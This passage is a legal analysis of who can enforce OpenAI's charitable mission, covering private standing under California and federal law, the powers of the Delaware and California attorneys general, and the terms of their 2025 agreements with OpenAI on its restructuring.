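Together, these rules mean that the wider the group a charity promises to benefit, the weaker each member's claim. A pastor can enforce a trust for one pastor's salary, and the thousand or so dissidents in the Yahoo case were few enough to sue. But a California court has openly worried about allowing suits by members of a group of hundreds of thousands. If OpenAI's founders had promised free AI tutoring to the public schools of one small town, a school there would have had a fair chance of enforcing the promise. They promised to benefit everyone instead, so far fewer people can enforce it.

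### The separate test in federal court

A plaintiff who is allowed to sue under charity law may still fail in federal court. Under Article III of the US Constitution, federal judges can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury that affects them in particular. Midpage's *Depu v. Yahoo! Inc* (2018) lists the Supreme Court's *Spokeo* decision as the authority for this rule. The defendant's conduct must also have caused the injury, and a court order must be likely to remedy it. Even a reasonable worry that a powerful technology is in the wrong hands is not usually enough to meet these requirements.

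Article III does not bind state courts, so a plaintiff can avoid this test by suing in a California court. California's rules on who may enforce a charity's purpose would still apply.

The two tests screen out different people. Someone who lost a job to AI has an obvious injury but no particular stake in the Foundation. A director of the Foundation can sue under section 5142 without losing any money, but in federal court might have to sue on the charity's behalf and rely on the charity's loss.

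### Five possible plaintiffs

If the Foundation's directors gave up its power to appoint OpenAI Group's board in exchange for personal payments from investors, they would clearly breach their charitable duty. If neither attorney general acted, could an outsider sue?

A translator who has lost most of her clients to AI has a concrete loss, which helps her in federal court, but she would also have to connect it to the breach. Her clients left because machine translation became cheap, and they might have left even if the Foundation had kept all its powers. They might also be using another company's model. An order restoring the Foundation's control would not bring them back. Her position is no better under charity law, because millions of people work in jobs that AI may change and the Foundation's purpose does not single out any of them.

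A rival AI developer could more easily show an injury, such as lost customers. But a competitor's interests are often opposed to the charity's, and a judge would suspect the rival of wanting to weaken OpenAI rather than hold it to its purpose. Musk, who owns a competing AI business, met this suspicion in 2025, when California's attorney general declined his request to join the lawsuit. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that, in the attorney general's view, Musk had not shown how joining would benefit the public and seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for himself. Musk's company xAI was also a plaintiff, but Gonzalez Rogers noted that its claims were separate from the charitable trust claim. A rival with a grievance about competition normally has to rely on antitrust and unfair competition law.

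A safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI before OpenAI could argue that it has a special interest, because OpenAI's Charter promises to help such a project. Like the pastor in the Restatement's example, it would belong to a group of perhaps one. The argument would probably fail, since the Charter is a policy that the board can rewrite and the certificate of incorporation does not mention rival projects. Still, it is stronger than any argument based on the words "all of humanity" alone.

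A former OpenAI employee may know more about a breach than any official does, and Traynor cited this kind of knowledge as one reason for letting trustees sue. But an employee does not have a trustee's duty to manage the charity, and section 5142 covers officers and directors, not staff. Most OpenAI staff have also worked for the for-profit side since 2019. A former employee with shares in OpenAI Group would own part of the business but have no claim on the Foundation's assets.

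A former director of the Foundation would be better placed than a member of the public, but only if they had sued while still on the board. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a charity's director who sues and then loses the seat can continue the case, so a board cannot end the suit by voting the director out. OpenAI cites the same decision to argue that someone who has already left the board cannot bring such a suit.

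A group of former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief in Musk's case, which would have let them give the court information or arguments without becoming parties. The judge refused because she did not find the documents helpful, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

She had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, a youth-led nonprofit that campaigns for safe AI. Encode (2024) described itself as "uniquely qualified to represent the interests of the public" and supported Musk's request for an order to halt the restructuring. It did not ask to become a plaintiff, and it would have struggled to qualify as one, because caring or knowing a lot about a charity's purpose is not a special interest. In federal court, an organization also needs an injury of its own or a member who could sue. The US Supreme Court held in 2024,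 in a case about abortion pills, that a group cannot create an injury by spending money to oppose something.

A safety nonprofit that received grants from the Foundation would have a closer connection to it, but a New York judge turned away the Israeli college despite a similar connection. The nonprofit might also hesitate to sue its funder. Not For Private Gain, an open letter to the two attorneys general, takes the more realistic course of asking them to protect OpenAI's beneficiaries.

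The last example is a teacher in Nairobi who uses ChatGPT every day. Living abroad does not in itself rule out a claim, since the court in the Yahoo case let the dissidents sue even though they were Chinese citizens. The teacher's claim is harder because the Yahoo fund was meant for about a thousand people, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and the Foundation's purpose extends to everyone else as well.

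The teacher has a contract with OpenAI, but it only lets her use a product. Section 5142 requires a contractual interest in the charity's assets, which a subscription does not provide. If the product harmed her directly, she might have an ordinary claim for that harm, but that claim would not let her enforce the Foundation's purpose.

The teacher in Nairobi also has less political influence than an American would. Voters in Delaware, a state of about one million people, elect the attorney general who represents her interest in OpenAI. Californians elect their own attorney general, who also reviewed the restructuring. She can write to both officials but cannot vote in either election. Someone in Ohio cannot vote in those elections either, but can complain to a state attorney general and members of Congress. No American state officer answers to the teacher, and Kenya's government has no general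 power to supervise a charity in Delaware.

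## What an attorney general can do

A member of the public, such as a teacher in Nairobi, has to rely on the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Both can investigate the OpenAI Foundation and take it to court without having suffered any loss themselves. California has written most of its attorney general's powers into statutes, while Delaware's attorney general still works mainly from the common law, the rules judges have built up through their decisions.

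### Where the power comes from

English courts began enforcing charitable trusts for the poor and for churches in the fifteenth century. The attorney general brought such cases only occasionally at first but gradually became the main guardian of charitable property, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's handbook *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021). After the American Revolution, American courts refused to enforce charitable trusts under the common law alone. The Supreme Court changed that in *Vidal v. Girard's Executors* (1844), and in many states the attorney general then became responsible for enforcement.

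Delaware's legislature has added little to the attorney general's common law powers. The Delaware Code's chapter on the state's Department of Justice preserves whatever powers the attorney general held under the common law before 1969, without listing them. Courts have defined them instead. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Trustees of New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952) treated the attorney general as a normal party to any suit over a charitable trust. Wright (2026), in *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc.*, cited *Oberly v. Kirby* for the attorney general's "long-standing common law responsibility" to the beneficiaries of Delaware charities.

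California has a detailed statute, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which begins at section 12580 of the Government Code. Section 12598 gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts, protecting charities' assets and making sure that charities follow their articles of incorporation. The attorney general also keeps the common-law powers.

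The act also covers charities from other states. Section 12582.1 of the California Government Code defines charitable corporations to include those incorporated outside California that do business or hold property in the state for charitable purposes. OpenAI does both, and the California Attorney General (2025) relied on this definition in the October memorandum of understanding with it.

Delaware law still matters in a California case because, under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation normally governs what directors owe their corporation. The memorandum accordingly describes the Foundation directors' duties of loyalty and care as duties under Delaware law. California's attorney general could therefore have authority to sue but still have to win under *Oberly*'s standard, which is lenient toward directors.

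A coalition of nonprofits argued in an April 2025 petition to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the doctrine did not apply. OpenAI's lawyers declined to debate the point while cooperating with both offices, so the question remains open. California would have its best chance of avoiding Delaware law in a claim about charitable assets located in California.

### How an investigation starts

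The attorneys general of California and Delaware don't have to wait for a complaint. Section 12588 of the California Government Code allows the attorney general to investigate a charity just to find out whether it is carrying out its stated purposes. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in response to news of OpenAI's plans.

California also requires a charity to notify the attorney general 20 days before it sells or transfers substantially all of its assets, unless the deal is part of its ordinary activities or the attorney general waives the notice (California Corporations Code, section 5913). The charity does not need permission, but the notice gives the state time to ask a judge to stop the deal. However, 20 days is very little time to value a research lab.

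Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in California* reproduces a rule that a charity may not merge with a business without the attorney general's written consent. Another rule requires consent before a nonprofit that runs a health facility transfers a material amount of its assets to a for-profit company. A consent rule puts the burden on the charity, which cannot close the deal until the state agrees, whereas under a notice rule the deal goes ahead unless the state persuades a court to block it.

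It is doubtful whether the 20-day rule binds OpenAI, because section 5913, which sets the rule, does not mention out-of-state nonprofits, while the health-facility rule expressly covers them. The point could have mattered in 2019, when OpenAI's nonprofit transferred its staff and technology to the for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI's lawyers later told Bonta that it had reported the change to his office. They cited an annual registration report dated 30 November 2020, some 20 months after OpenAI announced the subsidiary.

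Delaware requires even less. Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in Delaware* lists no requirement to notify the attorney general of asset sales and no office that registers charities. The SLIHCQ Database's *Del. Code tit. 29, §§ 2530 through 2533* describes a conversion statute with a 180-day notice period, but the statute covers only nonprofit healthcare. A Delaware charity that builds AI can therefore transfer its main assets without telling the attorney general, who represents its beneficiaries.

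According to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025), Musk argued in his lawsuit that Delaware's investigation was welcome but that the state had already "dropped the regulatory ball".

### Getting the facts

Once an investigation is open, section 12588 lets California's attorney general order people to testify under oath and hand over records, even if they do not work for the charity. That could include an OpenAI Group executive, an investor, or the firm that valued the nonprofit's research in 2019. The statute requires witnesses to appear in the county where they live or where the attorney general finds them, so a witness outside California would be harder to reach.

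Delaware's attorney general can also subpoena witnesses and evidence. The statute's main subpoena power covers matters of "public peace, safety and justice", a phrase broad enough that people could argue over whether it includes a charity's internal decisions.

An attorney general's office may need outside experts to interpret the documents it obtains. For the OpenAI review, the Delaware Department of Justice hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company. When California sues over a charitable trust, it can recover its lawyers' and experts' costs from the defendants, and the judge decides how much the charity and the individuals each pay. If the judge finds the suit frivolous or brought in bad faith, the charity can recover its costs from the state.

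### What a court can order

Section 12591 of the California Government Code lets the attorney general go to court to make a charity comply with the act. The main remedies are the same in most states, but some would be hard to use against the OpenAI Foundation.

| Remedy | What the court orders | Difficulty in OpenAI's case |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | The board must stop a deal or take a step its purpose requires | Investors may already have relied on a completed deal |
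| Removal of directors | Directors must leave the board, sometimes with a ban on returning | California's removal rules may not cover a Delaware corporation |
| Accounting | Directors must show what they did with the charity's property | Much of the early property was research with no market price |
| Recovery of assets | Someone who wrongly received property, or caused its loss, must restore it | A buyer who paid fairly and knew of no breach has a defense |
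| Dissolution | The charity must close and pass its assets to another charity | Normally only Delaware can end a Delaware corporation |

California reserves the removal of directors for serious misconduct, such as fraud, dishonesty or gross abuse of authority. The attorney general can sue to dissolve a corporation that has "seriously offended" against the laws on charities, but must first give it 30 days' notice if it could correct the problem itself. The judge can order a milder remedy instead.

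Removing directors would usually serve OpenAI's purpose better than dissolving the Foundation. New directors could exercise the Foundation's control of OpenAI Group at once, whereas after a dissolution a court would have to find another charity fit to hold that control.

Most charity cases involve much smaller sums and more obvious wrongdoing. *State AG Update 2019*, from NASCO, the association of state charity officials, describes a California jury verdict of nearly $8.8 million against people who raised money for wounded veterans and enriched themselves. The court also dissolved the charities and permanently barred the defendants from charity work. In another California case, a charity, its directors and officers, and its accountant paid $410,000 to settle claims over misleading reports.

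An attorney general's power over a charity does not automatically extend to a company in which the charity owns shares. In a New York opinion on Leagle, a charity had been given shares in a business corporation, so the state's attorney general tried to sue the corporation over its directors' conduct and its failure to pay dividends. The court held that the attorney general lacked standing.

OpenAI's position is different because the Foundation controls OpenAI Group. But the New York case suggests that an attorney general who objects to a decision by OpenAI Group should first ask the Foundation's directors why they did not use their power to stop it.

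Under section 12596 of the California Government Code, the state's attorney general has ten years from the date a claim arises to sue, which is unusually long. The deadline would be about March 2029 for a claim over the March 2019 restructuring and October 2035 for one over the October 2025 recapitalization. The jury's finding that Musk sued too late does not shorten the attorney general's deadline.

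A bill from the California Legislature (2015) extended the same ten-year limit to suits against people who help a charity's directors break the law. This could affect an adviser or investor who knowingly helps with an unlawful deal. A charity can shorten the period by formally notifying the California Attorney General of a self-dealing transaction, which starts a two-year limit on suits over that transaction under the office's regulations. Delaware appears to have no equivalent ten-year rule. Its Court of Chancery usually asks whether the plaintiff waited unreasonably long and whether the delay harmed the defendant.

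### If Delaware and California disagree

Suppose the Foundation's board agrees to give up control of OpenAI Group in return for $200 billion to spend on grants. Delaware's attorney general considers the price fair and the grants consistent with the charity's purpose, but California's believes the charity is abandoning that purpose.

Neither attorney general outranks the other. If Delaware decided not to object, California could still ask a judge in San Francisco to stop the deal, because Delaware's decision would not be a court judgment. The judge would probably apply Delaware law to the directors' duties and might give weight to the Delaware attorney general's opinion, but would not have to follow it.

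OpenAI might try to prevent this by first asking Delaware's Court of Chancery to approve the deal. The US Constitution requires California's courts to respect a final judgment from Delaware. But the judgment would not normally bind California's attorney general unless they had taken part in the case. Courts in the two states could then reach opposite results, and the directors would have to appeal or change the deal.

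In practice, the stricter attorney general would have the advantage during the dispute, because investors are reluctant to close a deal that a court may undo. That advantage would only help to block actions. If one attorney general wanted the Foundation to take a new safety measure and the other thought it unnecessary, the board could decline to act until a court ordered it to.

Attorneys general have sued outside their own states before. Nakamura's *Delaware v. Florida First National Bank of Jacksonville* describes a 1979 case about a trust under the will of Alfred duPont. Trustees in Florida ran the trust, but some of its surplus income was for charities serving the people of Delaware. Delaware's attorney general sued in Florida, arguing that Delaware could enforce the trust because its people stood to benefit. The Foundation's purpose doesn't single out any state, so Ohio's attorney general,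 for example, would need some other connection, such as charitable work that the Foundation does in Ohio. Local News Matters noted in its coverage of Musk's case that most states claim authority over nonprofits that do business within their borders.

### What earlier cases produced

The best-known precedent for a charity with a very valuable business is Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. In 1993 it moved most of its operations into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. At first it argued that it owed no money to charity because it still controlled WellPoint. Consumer groups and legislators objected, and the dispute ended in 1996 with more than $3 billion going to two new health foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

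The state agency that regulated health plans led those negotiations, so the attorney general deserves only part of the credit. The result still shows how much a state can obtain when a charity needs its approval. OpenAI drew on the same history in 2025, when it appointed Robert Ross, a former chief executive of the California Endowment, to a commission advising on its nonprofit's work.

The coalition that petitioned Bonta cited the health conversions of the 1990s as a model. OpenAI's lawyers answered that OpenAI was not converting its nonprofit, and that those cases relied on statutes about health facilities. OpenAI did not need the consent that California requires of a hospital, but an attorney general can act without such a statute. NAAG's *Charities Regulation 101* explains that attorneys general may review a for-profit conversion under a specific law or under their *parens patriae* authority,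 the state's general power to protect people who cannot protect their own interests.

Delaware's best precedent concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which owned Hughes Aircraft, a major defense and electronics company. After Hughes died, the institute's executive committee tried to abolish the position of trustee and put itself in charge. As *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* recounts, the attorney general challenged the committee's power to do so. In 1984 the Court of Chancery appointed a new board, which sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors a year later for about $5 billion. The institute became one of the largest private funders of biomedical research.

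Both disputes left charities with large sums and new people to spend them. That was a good outcome for purposes such as health and medical research, which money can advance directly, but money alone would do less for OpenAI's purpose.

### Hershey and the pull of local interests

The chocolate maker Milton Hershey left control of his company to a trust for a school for disadvantaged children. By 2002 the trust held most of its wealth in Hershey shares, which was risky, and its trustees looked for a buyer for the company. Residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared that a sale would eliminate local jobs. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was also running for governor, won a temporary injunction against the sale. The trustees then turned down an offer of $12.5 billion from the chewing gum maker Wrigley and called off the sale.

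Critics argued that Fisher had protected the town and his own campaign at the expense of the school. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale cost the trust about $850 million. An attorney general has to protect a charity's beneficiaries, but the people who vote for the attorney general may want something else. Another law professor, Evelyn Brody, discusses the case in an article whose title, "Whose Public?", refers to this problem.

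Fisher's defenders could reply that Milton Hershey had built the town, the company and the school to support one another, so the town's welfare was relevant to the charity. Hershey's shares were also worth several times as much two decades later, but that does not show that the trustees were wrong in 2002, since they could not have known it and had good reason to spread their risk. Pennsylvania's legislature took Fisher's side. According to a legal guide from DCBA, a charitable trust there must now give at least 60 days' notice before a deal that ends its voting control of a listed company it received from its founder.

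Both states have economic reasons to favor OpenAI. California's memorandum mentions thousands of jobs, more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits, and OpenAI's plans to hire more people in the state. Delaware earns much of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. When Jennings announced her decision, Senator Chris Coons welcomed it partly because it reinforced Delaware's position "at the forefront of corporate governance" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

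None of this proves that either office put local interests first. But jobs in San Francisco are not part of the Foundation's purpose, and approving a plan for their sake would be the mistake Traynor found in *Holt*.

### How far to trust the attorneys general

Nobody can force an attorney general to sue, because courts leave that decision to the office's judgment. When Bonta declined to join Musk's case in April 2025, Musk's lawyer could do little except write back that the office had misunderstood Musk's bid for OpenAI, as Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. Voters in the two states can remove an attorney general, but few choose a candidate because of charity enforcement.

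The offices also have many charities to watch, and their means of doing so vary. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016), the first systematic study of charity oversight across 56 US jurisdictions, found no common legal model. Delaware's arrangements are modest. In the Marks Foundation case, the attorney general's lawyer was the state's director of consumer protection. The case concerned whether a court could backdate a widow's appointment to cover about $80,000 in donations after her husband, the family foundation's only director, had died. The department that handled the case also has to oversee the OpenAI Foundation.

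A small office depends heavily on what charities tell it. In its memorandum with OpenAI, California's attorney general said the office was "expressly and solely relying" on information and statements from OpenAI, though it could have used section 12588 to demand sworn testimony. Relying on the charity is quicker and keeps negotiations friendly, but it makes the state's approval unreliable if the charity's account is wrong.

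Attorneys general may also learn of a problem only after insiders fall out. In the Kirby case, three siblings sued their brother in 1986 over control of the family foundation, and Delaware's attorney general later joined the case to challenge the 1985 share swap. The final opinion came in 1991, almost six years after the swap. Frontier AI companies now release several major models a year, so a lawsuit that slow would end too late to stop a dangerous release.

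The main argument for relying on attorneys general is that they can achieve a great deal without a trial. A charity that needs investors cannot easily ignore an official who might sue at any time in the next ten years, and OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control though no court had ordered it to. An attorney general can also hire experts for an important case, as Delaware's did, and answers to voters, unlike a private plaintiff.

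This defense is strongest when the charity wants something the state can block, such as a restructuring that investors will not fund while the state objects. It is weaker after the deal closes, because the attorney general then has to notice a breach, find the staff to investigate it and be willing to sue one of the state's most valuable employers.

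## The Delaware and California conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's investors had set deadlines for its restructuring. In October 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business within two years, according to press reports cited in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Fortune reported that OpenAI could secure all of a later $40 billion round, led by the Japanese company SoftBank, only if it finished restructuring by the end of 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could therefore hurt OpenAI badly just by leaving the plan in doubt. They used this leverage to obtain about 20 conditions, which now govern how the Foundation controls OpenAI Group.

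### A year of review

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI had published a plan. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025), her spokesperson said such intervention "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. The state's fraud and consumer protection director, Owen Lefkon, took part in the talks with OpenAI, backed by lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and analysts from the investment bank Moelis & Company.

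The Delaware Department of Justice lists three aims for the review: the safety mission should come ahead of the business's profits, the nonprofit should keep control, and the nonprofit should get fair treatment in both money and access to OpenAI's technology. Jennings needed Moelis mostly to judge whether the financial terms were fair, because the nonprofit was giving up a claim on all profits above the investors' caps, and that claim had no market price.

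California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. His office wrote to OpenAI asking about the plan and the value of its assets, and requesting an answer by 8 January 2025, according to The Markup (2025). In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025), Bonta said the investigation had lasted a year and a half, which would mean it began in the spring of 2024.

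### The coalition's petition

On 9 April 2025 a coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity petitioned Bonta to sue. More than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labor groups signed. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described the petition as a formal step that would oblige Bonta to respond, though he could refuse.

The petitioners accepted that OpenAI's 2019 structure had been lawful on paper, because the nonprofit's board still controlled the new for-profit company. They argued that the board had since turned out to have no real control.

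The petitioners' main evidence came from November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, many of whom had a financial stake in the company, pressed for his return. Altman soon got his job back, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left the board. The petitioners argued that the board could not protect charitable assets if it could not fire the chief executive.

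The petitioners also objected to OpenAI's past conduct. They complained that it had dropped its open-source promise in 2020 and then used earlier donations for the new purpose. They also raised a tax complaint, arguing that the charity was being run to serve private investors. By the petition's account, Microsoft was entitled to 75 percent of profits until it recovered its $13 billion, and then to 49 percent up to a cap of about $92 billion. The nonprofit would get 2 percent in the meantime. The petitioners argued that the December 2024 plan would complete the process by ending the nonprofit's control.

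They asked Bonta to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the nonprofit's assets, and have OpenAI transfer those assets to charities with independent boards. They said the assets were worth at least the $97.4 billion that a group led by Elon Musk had offered for them that February.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered on 15 May, ten days after announcing that the nonprofit would keep control. Its lawyers could therefore say that the petitioners wanted to stop a conversion that nobody was planning. The nonprofit would appoint and remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation, and would have to consent to any sale of the company or change to its mission. The lawyers argued that Musk's bid was a sham, and that it was irrelevant because control was not for sale.

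OpenAI defended its past conduct by arguing that the nonprofit's charitable assets now consisted mainly of its stake in the for-profit, which nobody had accused it of diverting. Charities often work through businesses that also enrich other people, and OpenAI's lawyers gave the example of Mozilla, whose foundation owns the company that makes Firefox. They added that tax status was a matter for the Internal Revenue Service, as Bonta's office had written when it declined to join Musk's case.

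The lawyers also described November 2023 differently. They said that nearly all employees had supported Altman and that they saw no evidence the employees had acted out of greed. Since then, OpenAI had added five independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. The lawyers said OpenAI needed to change because many potential investors had declined to put money into the old structure, while Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion.

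The reply answers the demand to block the December plan, since OpenAI had dropped that plan, though the petition described it accurately at the time of filing. The reply is weaker on the events of November 2023. Better directors and a hotline do not stop employees and investors from threatening to leave, and employees can defeat a board just as effectively whether their motives are sincere or greedy.

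San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* described the petitioners' remedy as a transfer of the assets' assessed value to independent nonprofits, which would have followed the health conversions of the 1990s. This remedy had its own weakness, because it would have left new charities with a great deal of money but no say over AGI. Not For Private Gain, the other main coalition of critics, wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the company, and the attorneys general ended up closer to that position.

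### From the new plan to the signatures

Critics did not think the change of plan in May had solved the problem. Fred Blackwell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief executive, said in the foundation's *News Round-Up* that the assets belonged in an independent public trust with no ties to any for-profit interest. Not For Private Gain wrote to both attorneys general that the mission could lose its legal priority over profit even if the nonprofit kept control. The old for-profit had to put the mission first, but directors of a public benefit corporation only have to weigh it against profit, unless the new company's certificate of incorporation restored the mission's priority.

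By September the attorneys general were also worried about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and violent delusions. In a letter quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, they told OpenAI's board that "the recent deaths are unacceptable". They treated safe deployment as a requirement of the charitable mission that their offices would enforce.

OpenAI gave California notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October 2025. OpenAI executives had earlier told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company might leave California, but around the time of the notice Altman told Bonta that it would not threaten to leave if the state sued, according to a post by Altman quoted in Obsolete. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum dated 27 October. Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI closed the deal. Bonta told Fortune that California would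 "not be in court opposing" it.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out its terms in the first 21 of its 28 numbered paragraphs. Delaware's terms are nearly the same. The table matches the two sets of terms, using the paragraph numbers that Not For Private Gain (2026) gives for Delaware.

| Subject | Main terms | California | Delaware |
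|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Both entities stay in California, subject to their boards' duties | 1 | None |
| Control | The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and must approve listed changes | 2, 7 | 1, 5 |
| Mission | Both entities have the same mission and keep the OpenAI Charter | 3–6 | 2–4 |
| Safety | Only the mission counts in safety decisions, and a Foundation committee can halt a release | 8, 9, 11, 12 | 6, 7, 9, 10 |
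| Independence | Some Foundation directors stay off OpenAI Group's board | 10, 14–16, 21 | 8, 12–14, 19 |
| Resources | OpenAI Group gives the Foundation staff and technology without charge | 13 | 11 |
| Reporting | OpenAI Group publishes annual reports, and both entities meet officials | 17, 18 | 15, 16 |
| Notice | The attorney general gets 21 days' warning of major changes | 19, 20 | 17, 18 |

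**Control.** The Foundation holds Class N stock, a special class of shares in OpenAI Group. Under paragraph 2, it alone can appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds that stock, and it can also remove them. Under paragraph 7, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, or amend its charter or bylaws in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm. It needs the same approval to create other shares that vote on directors, except for some Class B stock.

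Stockholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). If the Foundation voted its 26 percent against removal, investors would need about 90 percent of the remaining shares. They could not reach that without Microsoft, which held about 27 percent of the company at closing. But the Foundation will probably have to sell shares to pay for its grants, and each sale makes it easier for investors to outvote it.

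The Foundation also has less direct power over the chief executive than the old nonprofit board had. In 2023 a simple majority of that board could fire Altman. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a vote of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors to fire the chief executive, according to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) summarizes his analysis. The Foundation could still remove the chief executive by replacing those directors first.

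Paragraph 3 gives OpenAI Group the same mission as the Foundation. Paragraphs 5 and 6 repeat duties that the Foundation's directors already had under Delaware law, such as acting in support of the mission. Repeating them still helps California, which can now argue that a breach of those duties also breaks an agreement that a California court can enforce.

Under paragraph 4, OpenAI Group must publish the OpenAI Charter. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the key concessions. But the Charter is not part of OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argued that the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project would bind the company only if the certificate included it.

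**Safety.** Paragraph 8 partly answers the coalition's objection from May. It requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but lets them weigh the mission against profit on everything else. The term "safety and security issues" is undefined, so the rule's scope depends heavily on how OpenAI interprets it. The rule surely covers decisions to release a model. Not For Private Gain criticized it for not clearly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict.

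Paragraphs 9 and 11 keep the Safety and Security Committee within the Foundation and give it an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's safety decisions. The committee can order precautions or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The details of its authority are in a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI has not published, and in a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that OpenAI must give to the attorney general but need not publish. In November 2025 the committee had four part-time members, three of whom also sat on OpenAI Group's board.

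**Independence.** The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of OpenAI Group, but paragraph 10 lets him attend all its board meetings and see what its directors see. Paragraph 14 gave the Foundation a year to have one director besides Kolter who serves only on its own board. All the others may serve on both boards.

Under paragraph 15, most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, with no relationship that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI Group's board decides who meets that test. Obsolete pointed out that three of the directors OpenAI counted as independent, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, run businesses that buy from OpenAI or stand to gain from its growth. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in their separate duties, which OpenAI Group's compliance chief provides with outside lawyers.

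Paragraph 13 is one of the stronger terms. It requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, any staff, research and models that the Foundation asks for and reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI Group cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's consent. However, the paragraph does not guarantee the safety committee its own budget or staff.

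OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group must be available every quarter. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who works with Not For Private Gain, said in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that these meetings are a minimum, since OpenAI would find it hard to refuse a request for more.

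Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to its mission, a charter amendment that removes or materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Delaware gets notice of the first three. Going public is not one of the listed events, so OpenAI Group could do it without giving this notice if the Class N rights stayed the same.

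### What kind of agreement it is

A promise commits someone to do something, while a representation is a statement of fact that someone else relies on. A court can order a party to keep a promise, but a false representation mainly gives the other side a reason to withdraw from the deal.

The memorandum mixes promises with statements of fact. Its first 21 paragraphs come under the heading "Representations", but the next line reads "It is therefore agreed". Many of the paragraphs are explicit promises, such as that OpenAI Group *will* publish reports and that the Foundation *will* give 21 days' notice. Others describe the structure at closing. For example, paragraph 8 states that OpenAI Group's certificate "contains" the safety rule, which was true at that time.

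If OpenAI Group later deleted the safety rule from its certificate, OpenAI could argue that paragraph 8 was accurate when it signed and promised nothing about the future. California could answer that the parties "agreed" to all 21 paragraphs and that a safety rule OpenAI Group could delete the next day would be pointless. California has the better argument, but it would not need to make it if the drafting had been clearer.

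Under paragraph 7, the Foundation would have to approve the rule's deletion because the rule is in the same article of the certificate as the mission. But paragraph 19 might not require notice of the deletion. It covers changes to the *mission*, and OpenAI could say that the mission's wording had stayed the same.

Another difficulty is that OpenAI Group is not named as a party, although many of the promises concern what it will do. The parties are the attorney general and the Foundation, which signed under its old name, OpenAI, Inc. If OpenAI Group failed to publish a report, California's simplest course would be to sue the Foundation for not using its power over the company. That works only while the Foundation has such power.

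Under paragraph 24, San Francisco's Superior Court hears any dispute, so California does not have to argue over whether it can enforce these terms outside Delaware. Under paragraph 27, the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. It therefore binds OpenAI under future attorneys general, though any of them could agree to end it.

California promised in paragraph 22 not to object to the recapitalization, provided that OpenAI left out no material facts, its business did not change in a way that made its information out of date, and the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. If OpenAI had hidden a forecast that made the nonprofit's old profit rights far more valuable, California would be free to challenge the deal. It is less clear whether California could do so over a change in the business after closing. Paragraph 22 sets no end date for that condition, but OpenAI could reasonably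 argue that every growing company changes and that the condition covered only the period before closing.

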